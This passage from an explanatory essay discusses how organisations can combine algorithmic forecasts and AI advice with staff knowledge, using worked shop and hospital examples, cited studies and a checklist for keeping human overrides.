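Another option is for the algorithm to recommend a decision only in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a simulated hiring task with 25 decisions per person. The algorithm that helped people most was designed on the assumption that they would change their minds only when they were uncertain. People using it did better than people alone and better than the best algorithm alone. To build such a system, a company needs records of where its staff make mistakes and which applicants turned out well.

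Finally, the system can give less detailed advice. In the fact-checking experiment, people did just as well with three broad levels as with exact probabilities. But rounding can matter to someone with private information. A rounded probability of 57% could stand for anything from 40% to 68%. Someone with weak evidence that a statement was true should still reject it if the exact probability was 41%, but accept it if it was 67%.

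### Telling the system what you know

With a language model, the manager can type in news for which the forecasting program has no input, and ask for a revised forecast.

The manager no longer has to work out alone how much the canteen matters, but the system might get this wrong too. The message must include how the manager heard the news, so that the system can take into account how reliable the news is. The shop should also check the revised forecasts against sales, as it would check the manager's own adjustments.

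News that the system has already used is public information in the sense used here. If the manager receives a revised forecast of 232 lunch boxes and then adds 32 for the canteen, the manager has counted the news twice. The system should therefore show the forecast before and after the revision, and the reason for the change.

A separate problem arises when the manager also consults a personal AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses how an organisation might respond. Suppose the shop's best forecast is 200, but it expects the manager's assistant to predict 180. If the manager will average the two numbers, the shop could display 220 to bring the average to 200. But a manager who does not consult the assistant will then order 220. The shop does not know whether the manager will consult the assistant, and no single number works in both cases.

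Exaggerated forecasts would especially harm people with private information. A manager who knows about the canteen needs to start from the program's best prediction rather than an exaggerated forecast of 220.

Liu and Sinchaisri also argue that people will trust a personal assistant more if they believe it knows private details relevant to the task. Their experiment, with 69 participants, tested how people use such advice, not what happens when they share private information. Participants who had advice from both a company's AI and a personal AI gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. When getting the personal AI's advice took an extra step, some participants did not seek it, and others tried but failed. A shop that relies on managers to type in their news should expect some of it to be missing for similar reasons.

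As systems read more sources, less information stays private. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated how their results would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. By itself, the newer model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with internet access and 80.4% without it. People could already search the internet, so giving the model access turned some of their private information into public information.

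The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of the statements for people to judge, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But their contribution would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, and requiring people to make every decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These projections assume people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

Fact-checking suits such a system unusually well because most of the evidence is already online. The head teacher's news may exist only in a conversation, where even a better model could not access it, and the manager may have promised to keep it confidential.

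### What no arrangement can guarantee

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a limit on combining a person's and an algorithm's predictions for yes-or-no decisions. If a fixed rule uses only their two probabilities and is never less accurate than the *worse* of the two, it must essentially always follow the same one, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

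An invented example shows why. Two hospitals each have 150 patients, and in both, the doctor and the algorithm give the same probabilities.

| Doctor's probability | Algorithm's probability | Patients | Ill in hospital A | Ill in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The doctor and the algorithm are calibrated in both hospitals. For example, the doctor gives 100 patients a 90% probability, and 90 of them are ill. Each would also be right about 120 patients alone. But the best way to combine them differs:

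| Rule | Correct in hospital A | Correct in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the doctor | 120 | 120 |
| Always follow the algorithm | 120 | 120 |
| Follow whichever is more confident | 110 | 130 |
| Diagnose the disease only if both say 90% | 130 | 110 |

To decide which rule to use, a hospital needs to know what happened to the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagreed, which it can't learn by looking at their records separately. Peng and colleagues point out that successful methods of combining predictions rely either on this kind of joint record or on the two sources being independent. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for collecting data before choosing a rule, but we can infer little from it about how often collaboration works once the data exist.

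It is always safe to follow a calibrated person who is completely certain, whatever the algorithm predicts. It is not always safe to follow one who is 95% sure, because they may be right less often than that when the algorithm disagrees. An organisation can therefore let the algorithm decide and allow people to correct only its obvious errors, such as failing to account for a broken leg.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study when someone making numerical predictions can use an AI of unknown quality with no risk of increasing their average error and some chance of reducing it. If the person knew how good the AI was, they could do this whenever it provided new information. If they don't know, it depends on whether they and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

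If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can safely make a small adjustment towards what is new in the AI's prediction, provided the AI is known to have at least some minimum link to the truth. If they tend to err in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement is possible only when:

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors (a measure of how strongly they move together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and s is the share of the variance in the person's predictions that is error. Suppose δ is 50 and 40% of the variance in a novice's predictions is error. Then γ must be below 20 to guarantee that the AI will help. For an expert whose share is 10%, γ must be below 5. It is therefore harder to guarantee that an unfamiliar AI will help someone who predicts more accurately.

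Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated in real forecasting and social science data. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably eliminate it. A shop that adopts a new AI should therefore compare the AI's predictions with actual sales for some time before managers rely on them.

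### Keeping a way to override

Most of these arrangements work best when designers know what information the algorithm lacks. They can then add the missing data, ask for an adjustment, or assign the affected cases to people. But nobody designing the shop's program would have thought to include a school canteen in a list of missing information. If the program alone orders lunch boxes, the manager needs a way to pass on news about the canteen.

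The case against overrides is that people see exceptions everywhere. In the fact-checking experiment, leaving every decision to people instead of automating the confident cases cost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. How much an override channel costs, however, depends on how often people misuse it and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a good override gains G and a bad one loses L. The channel is worth keeping if the share of good overrides is above:

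L / (G + L)

If an override saves the shop $200 when the exception is real and costs it $20 when the exception is imagined, overrides are worth allowing as long as more than 9% of them respond to real exceptions. If both amounts are $50, at least half must do so. The case for overrides is therefore strongest where missing an exception would be disastrous and a false alarm would cost little, and weak where the two errors cost about the same and staff have a poor record.

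The shop can keep most of the benefit by letting the manager override the program only for a reason that someone else can check, such as the head teacher's letter. This rule is close to the exception that Peng and colleagues identify, and it also lets people correct errors in the data. If the same reason keeps coming up, the shop can add it to the program's inputs.

### Choosing an arrangement

An organisation can work through these questions in order:

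1. Can it give the algorithm the missing information as data? If so, it should do this first and then check whether people still know anything useful.
2. Can people say how much their remaining information should change the prediction? If so, it can ask for an adjustment and let a program decide what share to apply.
3. If not, do past results show which cases the algorithm decides better and which ones people do? If so, it can divide the cases.
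4. Does seeing the algorithm's prediction help people with the cases they keep? It can test this by showing the prediction in a random half of them.
5. How can someone report an exception that nobody planned for? Automated cases need an answer to this as much as the others.

For the shop's weekly forecasts, the program can use data on promotions and school term dates. The manager can enter an adjustment for other news, along with the source of that news. Until there are records, the program could apply half of each adjustment, which is better than ignoring it as long as the right share is above a quarter. After a few months of sales, it can estimate the right share for each source. For kettles and similar products, the program can make the final forecast unless the manager overrides it because of news they can back up.

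In a hospital that reads chest X-rays, dividing the cases between the AI and radiologists is more promising than asking radiologists to adjust the AI's predictions. The hospital can add laboratory results and vital signs to the AI's inputs, but radiologists may find it hard to say by how many percentage points a patient's history should change the probability of a diagnosis. The AI could handle images that it rates as normal with high confidence, unless the treating doctor has flagged the patient beforehand because of something in the history. Radiologists would read the rest and make a first judgement before seeing any AI prediction.

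The hospital would also need to send a random sample of the automated cases to radiologists and follow up the patients, because otherwise it might never discover what the AI had missed. It should track how often each doctor flags patients and what the radiologists then find, because a doctor who flags everyone, perhaps from fear of blame, would send all the cases back to the radiologists.
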